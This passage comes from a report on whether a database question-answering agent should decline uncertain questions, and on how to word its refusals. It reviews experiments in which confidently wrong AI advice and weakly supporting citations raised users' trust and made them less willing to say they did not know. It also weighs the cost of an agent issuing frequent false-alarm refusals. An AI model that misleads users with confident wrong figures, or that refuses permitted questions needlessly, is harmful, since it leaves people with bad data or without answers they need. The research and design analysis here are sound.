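Wrong answers can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. The researchers asked each participant six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer any of them. They chose details that their language model nearly always got wrong.

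In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 percent of the questions when they had no AI and 6 percent when they could consult one. The third experiment also measured confidence. In two of its four groups, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| | No AI, no money at stake | AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
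|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Right answers | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Confidence, from 0 to 100 | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

When money was at stake, access to the AI nearly doubled people's confidence and halved their correct answers. When no money was at stake, access raised confidence to about two and a half times its level without AI. Having money at stake made people consult the AI slightly less often but did not restore their willingness to decline questions. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared unprompted, and people with no money at stake declined only 1 percent of questions, compared with 35 percent without AI.

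Marcoccia and colleagues also describe work by Shaw and Nave (2026), in which people who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate but more confident. In both cases the advice was deliberately wrong, so the size of the effect may differ for an agent that is usually right.

These results support declining only indirectly, because the experiments compared wrong AI advice with no AI at all, and nobody received a refusal. An uncertain figure from a database agent may remove the doubt that would have led the asker to check with a colleague. But people without AI were not especially cautious either, and gave wrong answers to about 55 percent of the questions when no money was at stake. An asker whose question the agent declines may likewise guess, reuse an old figure or ask another chatbot.

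### Saying "I'm not sure"

An agent can also express doubt about an answer it gives. In an early test, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". According to Karnatak and colleagues, such phrases can reduce over-reliance and improve accuracy. Nahar and colleagues report that the phrases also lowered people's confidence in the model, so people reported less trust while using the answers better.

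More recent work suggests the effect depends on what the warning is attached to. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty on individual tokens, on the relations stated in an answer, and on the whole answer.

| Where the AI showed its uncertainty | Effect |
|---|---|
| Individual tokens | People agreed with the AI more often, without getting better at finding its errors |
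| Relations stated in the answer | People were less confident in their own final answers, and clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches |
| The whole answer | People were less confident in their own final answers |

People who saw warnings on relations also said they relied more on the AI, including its information about uncertainty. They may have relied on the warnings instead of checking for themselves. If a database agent highlights one doubtful column, the asker could likewise assume that everything else is right.

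Showing evidence for an answer carries a similar risk. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites experiments in which access to sources could help people spot wrong answers, but citations could also raise trust even when they gave weak support. If an agent cites a glossary entry for "revenue" and then filters on the wrong date, the citation may make the wrong figure more convincing.

A database agent can often state exactly what it is unsure about. "$520, counting orders by the date customers placed them" gives the manager an assumption to confirm or correct, which "$520, but I'm not sure" does not. The experiments here tested general expressions of doubt and visual markers, so the advantage of a precise statement is an inference.

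### What carries over to database answers

None of these experiments used a database agent. The finding that people don't learn to distrust wrong answers without feedback is the most likely to apply to database agents, because people who can't read SQL rarely get feedback.

The benefit for self-rated experts is less certain to carry over to database agents. Participants in the abstention experiment had to weigh the AI's advice against a choice they had already made. A manager who asks for a total usually has only a rough expectation to compare with the answer, so abstaining would relieve less of a burden. It is also unclear which kind of expertise would matter. The experiment measured confidence in the same subject as the decisions, but a sales manager may feel expert in sales and not in SQL.

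Even if these effects carry over, the errors the agent withholds probably matter more. The table applies the acceptance rates from the abstention experiment to the two agents described at the start, and assumes that people accept right and wrong figures equally often.

| Per 100 questions | Right figures used | Wrong figures used |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, agent always answers | 31 | 8 |
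| Self-rated experts, agent declines 20 | 38 | 4 |
| Others, agent always answers | 59 | 15 |
| Others, agent declines 20 | 49 | 5 |

For the others, abstention removes about nine wrong figures and ten right ones. The agent withheld about six of those right figures, and a reviewer can still supply them. The other four are lost because people accept fewer of the answers they receive. Whether abstention is worthwhile depends on the cost of a wrong figure, but it clearly is at the earlier prices of $200 for a wrong answer and $15 for a review.

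The benefit depends on the agent declining the right questions. If it declined 20 at random, people would use about 44 right figures and 11 wrong ones from the rest, a much worse result for the same number of refusals.

A company that tests whether declining to answer improves its own staff's trust should report results separately for confident and less confident users, as Wolczynski and colleagues recommend. In their experiment, the effects were opposite for the two groups, and a single average would have hidden them. The company should also measure more than satisfaction, since Nahar and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals.

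### Wording a refusal

When a manager asks for customer satisfaction by store, a bare refusal would be "I can't answer that." A fuller one could say:

"I can't rank the stores by customer satisfaction, because the data I can search doesn't include it. I can list returned orders by store, but those don't measure satisfaction. I've sent your question to the customer research team, who will reply by noon on Thursday."

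The fuller message includes a reason, what the agent can answer, and who will follow up. The evidence is stronger for some of these parts than for others.

| Part of the message | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The reason | Nahar and colleagues found that it raised satisfaction when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent |
| What the agent can answer | Wester and colleagues (2024), as Nahar and colleagues describe their work, found that people took refusals better when these informed or redirected them than when they were brief denials |
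| Who will follow up, and when | No experiment described here varied this |
| A policy explained in advance | Everyone in Wolczynski and colleagues' abstention group read one, so its separate effect is unknown |

Nahar and colleagues also describe a study by Zheng and colleagues (2025) in which people viewed refusals more favorably when given an explanation, but still preferred to get what they had asked for. Much of this earlier research concerned requests that a model refused on safety grounds. People may be less offended to hear that a column doesn't exist than to hear that their request is inappropriate.

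In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the reason for declining was a short statement that the AI had found either too little information or conflicting information. A database agent can be more specific, because the handoff record already shows what triggered the escalation. If the trigger was an access rule, the agent should use the vaguer wording recommended earlier, so that the reason doesn't reveal restricted data.

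Even when an AI refused rarely and gave a reason, people were slightly less satisfied overall than with an AI that never refused. Polite wording won't stop users from losing patience with an agent that raises many false alarms, so the company should reduce those before it refines the message.

The promise of a follow-up may be the most important part of a refusal for someone who needs the figure, because it is the only part that leads to an answer. A company could test this by adding the reviewer's name and deadline to a random half of its refusals, then comparing how many people in each half wait for the reviewed figure and how many rephrase the question until the agent gives them a number.
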